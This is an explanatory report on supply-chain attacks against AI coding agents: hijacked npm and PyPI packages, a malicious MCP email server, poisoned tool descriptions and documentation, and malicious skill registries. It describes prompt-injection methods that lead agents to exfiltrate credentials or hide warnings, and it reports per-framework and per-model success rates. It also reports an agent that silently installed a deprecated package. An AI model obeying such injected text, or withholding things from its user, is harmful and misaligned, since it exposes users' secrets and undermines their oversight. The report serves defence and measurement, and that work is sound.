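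Tenable and SC Media both described these attestations as SLSA Build Level 3, which would mean that the highest level had failed. But the SLSA project says that npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, and that a Level 3 builder would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but TanStack's account supports its claim. The attacker needed a cache that one build could poison for another and a token that ordinary build steps could read, and Level 3 prohibits both.

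A user who checked the attestation against the expected repository, workflow and branch would still have accepted the malicious packages. SLSA suggests an alert for any package published from a failed run, which would have flagged both batches within minutes. An independent group could also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines. The malicious code was in the cache, not the source, so the rebuilt package would have been clean and would not have matched the one on npm.

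GitHub has since closed part of this route. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (GitHub, 2026) lists changes from June that stop less trusted workflows from altering a shared cache. By default, GitHub's standard tool for fetching code also blocks code from strangers in the kinds of workflow that attackers most often exploit. A project that wants Level 3 on GitHub must run its build through a shared workflow that someone else wrote. The project's users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

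### Publishing rights tied to a name

In the Red Hat attack three weeks later, the attacker did not need a flaw in the build pipeline. They had access to a maintainer's GitHub account, probably through credentials stolen from the maintainer's computer. Red Hat's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, so the attacker created temporary branches, some of which existed for only a second or so, and added a release workflow to each. Boost Security explains that npm accepted the packages these workflows published because it checks the workflow's organisation, repository and file name, but not its branch or contents. The added workflows had the same file name as the real one, so they passed.

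The attestation here named the temporary branch, so a user who accepted only packages built from the main branch would have rejected these. Level 3 would not have helped, because an isolated builder would still have built the attacker's code from the attacker's branch. Maintainers can prevent this attack by tying publication to a GitHub "environment" that accepts only protected branches, but the setting is optional. Boost Security, which published its analysis while the attack was still under way and asked for corrections, inferred from the successful uploads that Red Hat had not used the setting.

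Attackers had used a hijacked developer account in a similar way against SAP in April. In both the SAP and TanStack attacks, the malicious commits carried the name "claude", as though Anthropic's model had written them. TanStack found that the identity used in its case was fabricated. Commits under that name may look routine to a team that uses coding agents.

In October 2026, another weakness came to light in how npm recognised trusted publishers. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article in The Next Web, reports research by the security company Bloom Security. npm's trusted publishing identified a GitHub repository by its name and ignored its permanent ID number. If a stranger obtained the name of a repository that npm still trusted, as the DentalAI example showed can happen with models, npm could not distinguish the new owner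 from the old one. The attacker would not need to steal a credential, and the attestation would correctly name the expected repository.

Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. Most were probably obscure, since that averages fewer than 7,000 downloads each, while LiteLLM alone gets 15 to 20 million a week. Bloom counted packages that someone could have taken over, not actual attacks. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. It had already dealt with the same weakness elsewhere. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that the identity tokens of new repositories would include permanent ID numbers, so that cloud services relying on those tokens could tell a new owner from the previous one.

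### Packages that an agent chooses

A developer who adds a dependency usually has some reason to trust it, such as a colleague's recommendation, but a coding agent may install one because an error message mentioned it. According to Adebayo, Bloom found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting those packages' own dependencies. These are a vendor's figures from its own customers, and they aren't entirely consistent. The article also gives two to three direct installations a day for developer machines, which comes to less than 100 a month unless the rate is per agent, since such a machine can run five or more. Even the lower number is more than most developers would examine one by one.

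Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages with the trusted publishing flaw. The flaw left the package open to takeover, but the package did not necessarily contain malware. Neither the agent nor a human developer could have known about the flaw.

An agent may also request one of the invented package names mentioned earlier, which an attacker can collect by running the same model. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open models named did not exist. When the researchers ran prompts that had produced an invented name ten more times each, the same name came back every time in 43% of cases. This repetition makes it practical for an attacker to guess which names to register.

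Those models are more than two years old, and the rates probably do not hold for current agents, which can search a registry before installing anything. A search catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, the installer will find the package, which may even carry a valid attestation from the attacker's own repository. Pinning a version does not help either if the agent invents the name and pins it in the same step. A company can prevent these installs by limiting its agents to an approved list of packages, but this causes a delay whenever an agent needs a new one.

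The Red Hat attackers also targeted coding agents without using a package, by adding settings files to working branches in two of the company's repositories. When a developer opened one of these branches in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or in the code editor VS Code, the settings started a hidden script on the developer's computer. Removing the malicious packages from npm would not remove these branches. Boost Security advises developers to inspect such settings before opening an unfamiliar branch in an editor or agent.

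### Lockfiles, waiting periods and install scripts

A lockfile pins every package that a project uses, including indirect dependencies, to an exact version and hash. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers is not enough, because it contains no hashes. A project with a lockfile from before 24 March 2026 would have kept its old copy of LiteLLM throughout the attack. The tools in the build pipeline need to be pinned too, since the LiteLLM compromise started with an unpinned scanner.

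GitHub's workflows have been difficult to pin completely because a reusable build step can call further steps that its user cannot pin. GitHub began a public preview of lockfiles for workflows on 14 October 2026. Boost Security's *Pinning the Unpinnable* (2026) found that the locked steps did not change even when the originals did. Boost also found an error that let a commit from a stranger's copy of a repository pass as part of the original. GitHub corrected the error on its servers within hours, but a fix to its command-line tool was still pending.

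A lockfile must eventually be updated, and the update can bring in a malicious version of a package. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, reduces this risk by making the installer ignore any version younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as its example. In July 2026, GitHub made three days the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing routine updates.

Three days would have been more than enough in the attacks for which times are available. PyPI received the first report of the malicious LiteLLM release after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the release 1 hour and 12 minutes later. For telnyx, the whole process took 3 hours and 42 minutes. TanStack says that an outside researcher reported its malicious packages within about 20 minutes, although its own timeline suggests closer to half an hour after the first batch. Removal took longer because npm does not let maintainers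 withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to wait for npm's staff, and it expected this to add hours during which people could still install the malware. In the Red Hat attack on 1 June, npm had removed the malicious versions by the evening.

All these attacks were easy to notice, though. TanStack's maintainers consider themselves lucky that the malware broke their tests, and think a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Malware that stayed inactive for a week would outlast a three-day wait. Quick detection also depends partly on people who install new versions immediately. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and some of those would have come later if everybody had waited three days. Waiting is still worthwhile, because security companies that scan new releases would catch many attacks in the meantime. It offers little protection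 against package names that models invent, because an attacker can register one months before a model tries to install it.

A waiting period can also delay the fix for a known flaw. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, exempt security updates by default. A company that sets a waiting period in its installer should check that urgent fixes still get through.

Turning off install scripts removes the easiest way for a worm to spread, because these scripts run during installation, before anyone uses the package. GitHub announced in June 2026 that version 12 of npm would disable them by default. Some popular packages need them, so users can approve individual scripts. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that in earlier versions, a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could still run code during installation even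 with scripts disabled. The TanStack malware arrived as a Git dependency, and version 12 blocks these by default as well.

Maintainers can also slow a worm by using staged publishing, which npm has offered since May 2026. It holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Boost Security thinks this would have stopped the automated releases from Red Hat's account. Staged publishing is off by default, however, and few maintainers may turn it on.

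Disabling install scripts does not stop malicious code in the library itself. Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM carried its malware in an ordinary program file, which would run when somebody started that part of the software. A human developer might receive a warning after installing a package but before running it. However, a coding agent that installs a package to make a failing test pass will usually run the test a few seconds later, with whatever credentials it has.

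## The Postmark email server and other tools that agents connect to

People usually install local MCP servers from npm or PyPI, so a stolen publishing token or a hijacked build can compromise a server just as it can any other package. Once a developer connects a server, the agent calls it repeatedly, often with nobody checking how the server handles each request. In September 2025, the publisher of an email server exploited this lack of monitoring to collect other people's mail.

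### How postmark-mcp began to copy email

Companies use Postmark, an ActiveCampaign product, to send email such as invoices and password resets from their software. Postmark had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send mail through its service, but had not published the server on npm. According to The Hacker News (2025), an independent developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm on 15 September 2025. Koi, which sells security products, reports that the developer had taken Postmark's code and reused its name. The developer had a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects and maintained 31 other npm packages, so a user who looked up the publisher would have found little cause for concern.

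Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 only sent email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. That version added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every message, so the developer received a copy that the other recipients could not see. The agent got the usual confirmation that its message had been sent, so neither the model nor its user had any sign that something was wrong.

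Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because it behaved differently from earlier ones. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but computers that already had the server could keep copying emails. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

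No outsider knows how much mail the developer collected. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 messages a day. That would mean 3,000 to 15,000 copied messages a day, but only the download count was measured. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but here all fifteen good versions appeared within about two days.

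Several defences that work against the npm worms would have failed here. A three-day waiting period would have been too short, because Koi's report came eight days after the malicious version. For a later malicious version, 1.0.18, secure.software's *postmark-mcp* page shows nine days between publication and the malware report. Disabling install scripts would have made no difference, because the extra line ran only when the agent sent an email. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would not have blocked the copies, because they went out as part of ordinary messages. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have worked. Users could also have followed Postmark's advice to avoid any package under its name that its official documentation does not list.

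### Approval given once

Users of postmark-mcp had to decide only once, when they installed it, whether to trust it. Their agents kept calling the server under the same name after its code had changed.

Users may not notice an update. Noma Security, another vendor, found that an MCP server configured as "@latest" fetches the newest version of its package every time the agent loads, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). With that setting, a developer could have finished work with version 1.0.15 and started the next morning with 1.0.16. Skills are usually static files that users update by hand, so they are less likely to change unnoticed.

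Approval for a particular action can also last longer than the user intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by Ox Security, a security vendor. Ox connected a malicious MCP server to Claude Code running Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. It then requested a file of a type that often contains passwords and keys, and got it without another prompt. According to Ox, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow", and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. A newer model might have refused the second request, but by Anthropic's own account companies shouldn't rely on that.

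Asking the user to approve every email would not have exposed postmark-mcp either. The approval prompt could have shown only the recipient, subject and text that the model supplied, because the server added the extra address afterwards.

### Malicious text in a tool description

As the WhatsApp demonstration showed, a server's author can also attack through tool descriptions alone. For example, the description of a tool that tidies text files could include a second step, in which the model must pass a certain file to another tool. If the model follows the description, it makes the second call itself, and the tidying tool's code contains nothing malicious.

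The text that a tool returns can have the same effect, even if the tool's author is honest. Help Net Security describes an attack called ContextCrush, in which a developer asks the Cursor code editor for help and its agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library on a service called Context7. The documentation contains hidden instructions to read files on the developer's computer and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls.

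These attacks work only if the model obeys the text. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often it does. They updated a text-cleaning tool's description to request an extra, harmful call, then tested it in seven agent frameworks, all using the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The attack achieved its exact goal in 20.2% of tasks on average, but results varied widely by framework. In Claude Code the model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks, while in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, it never did. The altered description was present in both, so Kan and colleagues suggest that each framework's own prompts influence whether the model treats such text as part of the job.

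The choice of model also mattered. In Claude Code, an attempt to steal fake credentials succeeded every time with GLM-5.3-Flash, in 49% of tasks with Qwen-3.8-27B and never with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its thinking mode. The experiment did not include Anthropic's models, which Claude Code normally uses, so these figures don't show how safe the product is in its usual setup. They suggest that a company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the framework.

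### Local and remote servers

A company can read the code of a local MCP server and compare each new version with the last. A company that used postmark-mcp could have found the extra line this way.

Users cannot inspect the code that a remote server runs. Some operators publish source code, but The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by Ox's research lead, points out that the server may run different code. If the publisher of postmark-mcp had offered it as a remote service, users could not have inspected version 1.0.16. The tool list would have looked the same before and after the change, so a saved fingerprint of it would still have matched.

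But a remote server has less access to the user's computer. To take a file from a developer's laptop, the server's operator would have to get the model to send it, for instance by putting instructions in a tool description. The risk also depends on who runs the server. The vendor of a company's issue tracker already holds the company's bug reports, so using the vendor's remote server gives no new party access to them. Using a stranger's server for the same tracker would give the stranger access too.

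The address of a remote server can also pass to someone else, like the account names on Hugging Face. The Hacker News reports that Ox found 5,095 different hostnames among 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led to a server, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner of a domain would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, used consumer tunnelling services, which let people run a public server from a personal computer. An outage or a break-in at someone's home could affect every agent that depends on that server.

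### The tool update gap

Kan and colleagues use the term "tool update gap" for trusting a tool's new code because someone approved the old code. Their main experiment resembled the postmark-mcp case. They wrote a harmless tool for cleaning up text documents and had an automated reviewer approve it. They then replaced it with a version that had the same name, description and inputs and still cleaned up documents, but also either sent a file of fake credentials to another program, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a research note.

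They loaded the new version into Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. Each framework received 100 text-cleaning tasks for each kind of harm, 2,100 in total. The harmful action succeeded in all but two tasks, and users received correctly cleaned text in 99.6%. The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 97.6% and 95.9%, because it also averages in tests with other models. When the researchers submitted the harmful version for review at the start, the reviewer always prevented it from running. The frameworks do not run this review by default. The researchers added it to show how an update can avoid a check made only at installation.

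The high success rate is unsurprising, because malicious code inside a tool does not need the model to follow malicious instructions. The researchers loaded the updates themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often users receive one without noticing. More importantly, the new code kept the old code's permissions in all seven frameworks. Some frameworks asked the user to confirm each call, but the confirmation covered only the request to the tool, not the tool's code.

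The researchers then tested several ways to check an update before use. One measured how similar the new file was to the old one, another had a language model review the code, and another ran the tool in isolation and watched what it did. They repeated the language model review with obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read, sometimes to protect a commercial product.

| Check | Malicious updates | Legitimate updates |
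|---|---|---|
| File similarity, strict limit | Blocked 3 of 3 | Blocked 22 of 40 |
| File similarity, loose limit | Blocked 1 of 3 | Blocked none of 40 |
| Model review of readable code | Rejected 98.3% | Rejected none of 100 |
| Model review of obfuscated code | Rejected 6.7% | Rejected 7 of 100, undecided on 2 |
| Trial run in isolation | Raised an alert in 30 of 30 runs | Raised no alert in 30 runs |

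File similarity is a poor test because a change as small as the single line in postmark-mcp can be harmful. Model review did well on readable code, although the 98.3% comes from repeated reviews of only three malicious programs. A company could keep most of this protection by refusing obfuscated updates, but it would also reject some legitimate products. SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, had roughly this effect. It rejected all three malicious and all 20 legitimate updates that were obfuscated, but it passed the three malicious updates in readable form, so it would not be enough by itself.

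The trial run was the only method that worked on obfuscated code without raising false alarms, but it can reveal only what the tool does during the trial. The researchers built one version that detected the test environment, did nothing harmful in all ten trial runs and did harm in all ten runs under ordinary conditions. They also consider the cost a limitation, but in a test with long documents, a run took just under two minutes and cost less than one US cent in model fees, which seems affordable for a company that updates its tools every week or two.

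Kan and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a hash of the exact code the reviewer examined, including its dependencies, so that any change requires a new review. They also recommend restricting what a tool may do while it runs, because a reviewer can miss problems.

### Ox Security's study of MCP servers

Tying approval to a hash does not help if the first version was already malicious, which Ox's figures suggest is common among malicious servers. Between July and October 2026, the company analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or malicious tool descriptions, and 16% contained code that ran during installation or loading.

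Ox identified a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where nobody else could verify the code. Infosecurity Magazine does not specify whether these percentages refer to all the MCP servers in the study or only the flagged ones. If they cover only flagged servers, they are weak evidence about the servers that most companies use. An identifiable owner is limited reassurance anyway, because postmark-mcp had one. A study by Island, another vendor, found that 84% of MCP packages with a known number of maintainers had only one, according to SecurityBrief US. An attacker who took over that person's account could then be able to publish an update.

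The study also found that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed. This must be a share of the servers Ox judged malicious, since 82% of all MCP servers would be implausibly high. Pinning could have protected early users of postmark-mcp, who had a clean version to keep, but by Ox's count it could have helped with at most 18% of the malicious servers.

The true share may be somewhat higher, because Ox may not have seen the first published version of every server. A server that turned malicious in May would have looked malicious from the start to anyone who first examined it in July. The servers in that 18% could also account for more than 18% of the harm, because a server that behaves well for a time can attract more users before it turns malicious.

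Pinning also works only if the agent enforces it correctly. In *Plugin4Shell*, the security company AIR claims that an attacker could replace a trusted plugin, an add-on for a coding agent, despite hash pinning in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini. AIR advises users to update their agents, because the marketplaces that distribute plugins cannot fix the flaw.

Servers that no longer receive updates are also a risk. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that Glow Labs, part of a security company, found coding agents installing MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned. In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an old Anthropic example, which it apparently remembered from its training data, over GitHub's own. Glow found four serious flaws in these example servers. One, in a server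 that lets an agent control a web browser, allows an attacker to run any command on the user's computer through prompt injection. The maintainers archived the servers in May 2025 and do not plan to fix them. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaws, but people and programs have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

Glow examined only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested one of these servers, so its research doesn't show how common the mistake is. Telling an agent to look up a package first may not prevent the mistake. In one session the agent checked npm, learned that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. A check that the model cannot skip is more reliable. Many agent frameworks can run a company's own program before each command, and that program could block any MCP server version that is not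 on an approved list.

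## Malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Its users can find skills on ClawHub, where almost anyone can upload one. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported that Koi, the company that had exposed postmark-mcp, had examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious.

### False prerequisites on ClawHub

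All but six of the 341 skills belonged to a campaign that became known as ClawHavoc. Each posed as a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser, and came with professional-looking documentation. A prerequisites section told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords and other data. Windows users received a password-protected archive containing a program that recorded keystrokes to capture credentials.

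The skills gave directions to the malware but did not contain it, so a scanner that looked only for harmful code in the skill's folder could have missed the attack. Limiting the agent's permissions would not have protected Mac users, because the instructions told them to paste a command into the terminal themselves. An agent with terminal access might also have followed the instructions without asking. Koi found a few other skills that did not rely on a user or agent following such instructions. Some hid a connection to the attacker inside working code, and one sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside website.

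Most known attacks on ClawHub use false prerequisites. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for skill scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them use this method. A few large campaigns produced most of these skills, so the high share reflects the habits of a small number of attackers.

At the time of Koi's report, ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least one week old. This prevented someone from opening an account and uploading malware the same day. But an attacker could open several accounts in advance, and an account's age does not show who owns it.

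Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, responded by letting signed-in users report suspicious skills. ClawHub hides a skill by default once more than three people have reported it. At least four people therefore have to notice the problem, and some may already have installed the malware. Someone with four accounts could also hide 20 legitimate skills, because each user can have up to 20 active reports.

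### Copied skills on skills.sh

A cautious user could have avoided most of the ClawHavoc skills by refusing to install an unfamiliar program. The attackers on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, initially didn't ask users to install one. Zenity Labs, part of a security company, described their campaign in August 2026.

According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless while they gathered installs. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to collect passwords, cloud credentials and the keys developers use to log in to other machines, and to send them out with details about the computer.

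Skills therefore have the same update gap as tools. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) lists updates that request extra permissions, such as network or terminal access, as one form of this attack. A company could require a new review whenever an update does this. But a coding agent often has both kinds of access already, so a malicious update may not need to request anything. On skills.sh, pinning a clean copy would have been more useful than such a review.

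Zenity found that one family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but it could not say how many people the attack had affected. The total includes repeat installs by the same person, whether on the same computer or another one. Automated systems can add far more. A company whose build system installs five skills from the family 50 times a day would add about 7,500 installs a month. Attackers can also inflate the count, as they apparently did with the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face.

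Some genuine installs would have been harmless too. Anyone who installed a skill before the attackers changed it received a clean copy and would have been at risk only after updating it. Others may have had the malicious version, but their agent may not have loaded its full instructions, or the model may have refused to follow them. The number of victims could be a small fraction of 1.7 million, but it can't be estimated from that count.

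Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete their installed copies by hand. Anyone whose agent had run the malicious version also needed to replace the stolen credentials, which would keep working after the skill was deleted. If the assistant has long-term memory, that may need cleaning too. Palo Alto Networks researchers quoted in The Hacker News warn that attackers can plant instructions in OpenClaw's memory that take effect later.

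Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Reserving names early would help an attacker get past rules that apply more scrutiny to new names, much as opening accounts early would get past ClawHub's one-week rule.

### The AIR test

The attackers on skills.sh had to alter the skill, so anyone who had saved its hash could have detected the change. In June 2026, AIR, the security company that reported the Plugin4Shell flaw, demonstrated an attack that left the skill unchanged.

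AIR's skill directed the agent to a web page that AIR controlled and could rewrite at any time. The skill itself contained no malicious code. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR got the skill onto a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked it as safe. AIR then changed the page to collect the user's email address. The new content was deliberately harmless and collected nothing else, but an attacker could have used the same page to request credentials.

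AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Outsiders would need the company's records to check that figure, and AIR sells security products, so it benefits from a large number. It's also unclear what "reached" means. An agent that installed the skill but never opened the page would have been in much less danger than one that followed the new instructions. And because AIR paid for advertising, the figure would not show how far such a skill spreads without advertising.

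Other researchers could check the rest of the demonstration without AIR's records by building a similar skill, running it through the same scanners and then changing the linked page. The skill's files would stay the same, so its hash would still match and any signature would remain valid. A scanner that examines only those files cannot detect the change to the page.

A company can reduce this risk by copying any outside instructions into the skill's folder before the review, so that the hash covers them, and then blocking the skill from fetching anything else. Blocking would work for a fixed guide to writing release notes, but not for a skill that needs current information, such as today's exchange rates. Allowing only approved addresses would not be enough, because AIR's page kept its address when its content changed.

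### How common malicious skills are

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from about 0.1% to more than a third, in large part because the studies counted different things.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used one of the strictest definitions of a malicious skill. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that list skills from public GitHub repositories. They searched the code and text for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored credentials or hiding instructions in comments, and 4,287 skills contained at least one.

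They then ran each of these skills several times in an isolated environment, with a 60-second limit, and planted fake credentials to see whether the skill would steal them. They recorded suspicious behaviour in 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed those skills independently, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the other suspicious skills were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs. One attacker was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills, using a template to imitate well-known brands.

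The true number is probably higher. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed suspicious skills and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. At that rate, they missed about 80 among all the unconfirmed skills, which would raise the total to roughly 240, or 0.24%. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated within 60 seconds. If many of those triggers would have caused harm, the real rate could be many times higher.

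*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) covered more skills, 134,934 from three registries, but did not run them. Two reviewers read the skills that the scan flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious.

In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental flaws in skills. They collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and excluded malware, so their results don't measure how many skills are malicious.

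Security companies have published much higher figures. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng et al., 2026) cites a scan by Snyk, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of the ClawHavoc skills.

| Count | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, reported by The Hacker News | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills that Koi judged malicious | 341 (12%) |
| Snyk, cited by Shen and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | At least one security issue | 36.8% |
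| Cisco, cited by *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | Skills from the ClawHavoc campaign | More than 800 (about 20%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Harmful behaviour confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 on LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh | Harmful text confirmed by two reviewers | 131 (0.10%) |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 on ClawHub | Confirmed accidental flaws, excluding malware | 381 (0.8%) |

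Snyk's 36.8% is the share of skills with any security issue, which could include an honest mistake. Shen and colleagues also report that the scan found 1,467 "malicious payloads". But 1,467 is 36.8% of the 3,984 skills scanned, so this figure appears to count the same skills, including any whose issues were not malicious.

Cisco's 20% figure depends on the size of the registry at the time. If 800 skills were a fifth of ClawHub, it held about 4,000, roughly as many as Snyk scanned in February. Cisco published its figure in March, when Li and colleagues counted 48,682 skills, of which 800 would be only 1.6%. The attackers uploaded hundreds of skills to a small registry that then grew very quickly, so a percentage from February could be badly out of date a month later.

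Etteib and colleagues found even fewer malicious skills on ClawHub, 48 of 30,228, or 0.16%. ClawHub may have removed many of the earlier malicious skills by then, but the detector also missed some, especially those with a harmful installation command. A particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends not only on these rates but also on which skills people find and choose, and attackers imitate the popular ones.

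### Which threats are new

Most malicious skills steal credentials, send data out or download more malware, as malicious packages have done for years. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of its ClawHub samples are ordinary supply chain attacks adapted to skills. Some go further, and two of the paper's examples use the skill to redefine the agent's identity and goals.

Liu and colleagues identified 632 harmful elements in their 157 skills and found 84% of them in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in program code. Scanners built for packages concentrate on code and could miss much of this. Not all of the harmful text in the instruction file is meant to manipulate the model, however. The most common element, at 25%, was an instruction to download and run a script from elsewhere, which is an old technique.

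The newer attacks manipulate the agent. About a third of the harmful elements tried to change how the agent behaved or to get information out of its conversation. Some told it to hide warnings from the user, which has no real equivalent in an ordinary package. Of the 157 skills, 110 ran outside scripts without trying to override the agent's existing instructions, 16 tried to override the instructions without running outside scripts, and only eight did both.

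Non-malicious skills also inherit risks from the packages they depend on. Li and colleagues could identify exact dependencies for 3,128 skills, and about half used a dependency version with a publicly known vulnerability. In 78% of the affected skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months after first collecting the skills, the researchers found that 89% of the vulnerability warnings they could recheck still applied.

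Few of these vulnerabilities were useful to an attacker, though. Information from the agent could reach the vulnerable part of the dependency in only 47 of 1,555 affected skills, or 3%. Flaws in the skills' own code were much more serious. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by the agent could run as a command, and they exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tested in isolation. A company that checks only a skill's dependencies would therefore get many minor warnings and miss the more dangerous flaws.

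Installation instructions are a risk specific to agents, because the model reads them and may carry them out. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills on ClawHub had risky instructions in the main instruction file, compared with 40 that had them in an installation script. False prerequisites are harder to detect among these instructions because honest authors also tell people to download and run things. A scanner that rejected every such instruction would reject many legitimate skills.

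Li and colleagues also tested 200 skills that their scanner had flagged, using an agent that ran GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. They hid a command in outside content, for instance in place of the destination in a travel document. The command ran in 97 cases. In 95 of those, the agent had inserted the hidden command into its own terminal command, so it ran before the skill started and would have run even if the skill had no flaws.

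The researchers then gave the agent a different tool that passed the skill's inputs as plain text, so the terminal did not interpret them. The command ran in 10 of the 97 cases, compared with 92 when they repeated the test with the original tool. A newer model might resist more of these attacks, but changing the tool would help with any model. The company that maintains the agent framework can make this change once, without waiting for thousands of skill authors to fix their code.

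### A scanner for harmful instructions

Etteib and colleagues tried to make scanning for harmful instructions efficient enough to cover whole registries. Their method, Locate-and-Judge, divides a skill into parts such as paragraphs, lists and code blocks. A small language model reads the whole skill, and the software measures how much attention each part receives. Attention is a number calculated inside the model that indicates how strongly one piece of text influences its processing of another. The method is based on the assumption that an instruction must receive attention for an agent to follow it. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judges whether any of the five highest-scoring parts are malicious.

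In a laboratory test, the method raised no false alarms on 120 clean skills but caught only 52% of 21 malicious ones. Etteib and colleagues chose a strict threshold because they planned to review every alarm by hand. Using the same threshold to approve skills automatically would have let through almost half of the malicious ones.

Scanning all 134,934 skills from the three registries cost about $34 in fees for the larger model. Having that model read every skill in full would have cost an estimated $76. The two authors who reviewed 359 flagged skills agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. They put another 80 in a separate category for security-testing tools and could not agree on the remaining 121.

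The paper reports a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 83%, but this figure includes only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. Of all 359 flagged skills, the reviewers agreed that 36% were malicious. Even if every disputed skill were malicious, the share would be 70%. A company using the scanner would have to decide what to do with the disputed skills, which made up a third of those flagged.

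Etteib and colleagues also compared their method with NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Cisco's Skill Scanner on 78 of the reviewed skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 65 | Clean skills wrongly flagged, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Locate-and-Judge | 62 | 7 |
| SkillSpector | 13 | 1 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 10 | 0 |

The comparison favours Locate-and-Judge on malicious skills because the sample came from skills that either Locate-and-Judge or a full reading by the same larger model had already flagged. This selection also made the clean skills unusually hard to classify. The results still show that SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner miss many malicious skills, so passing these scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

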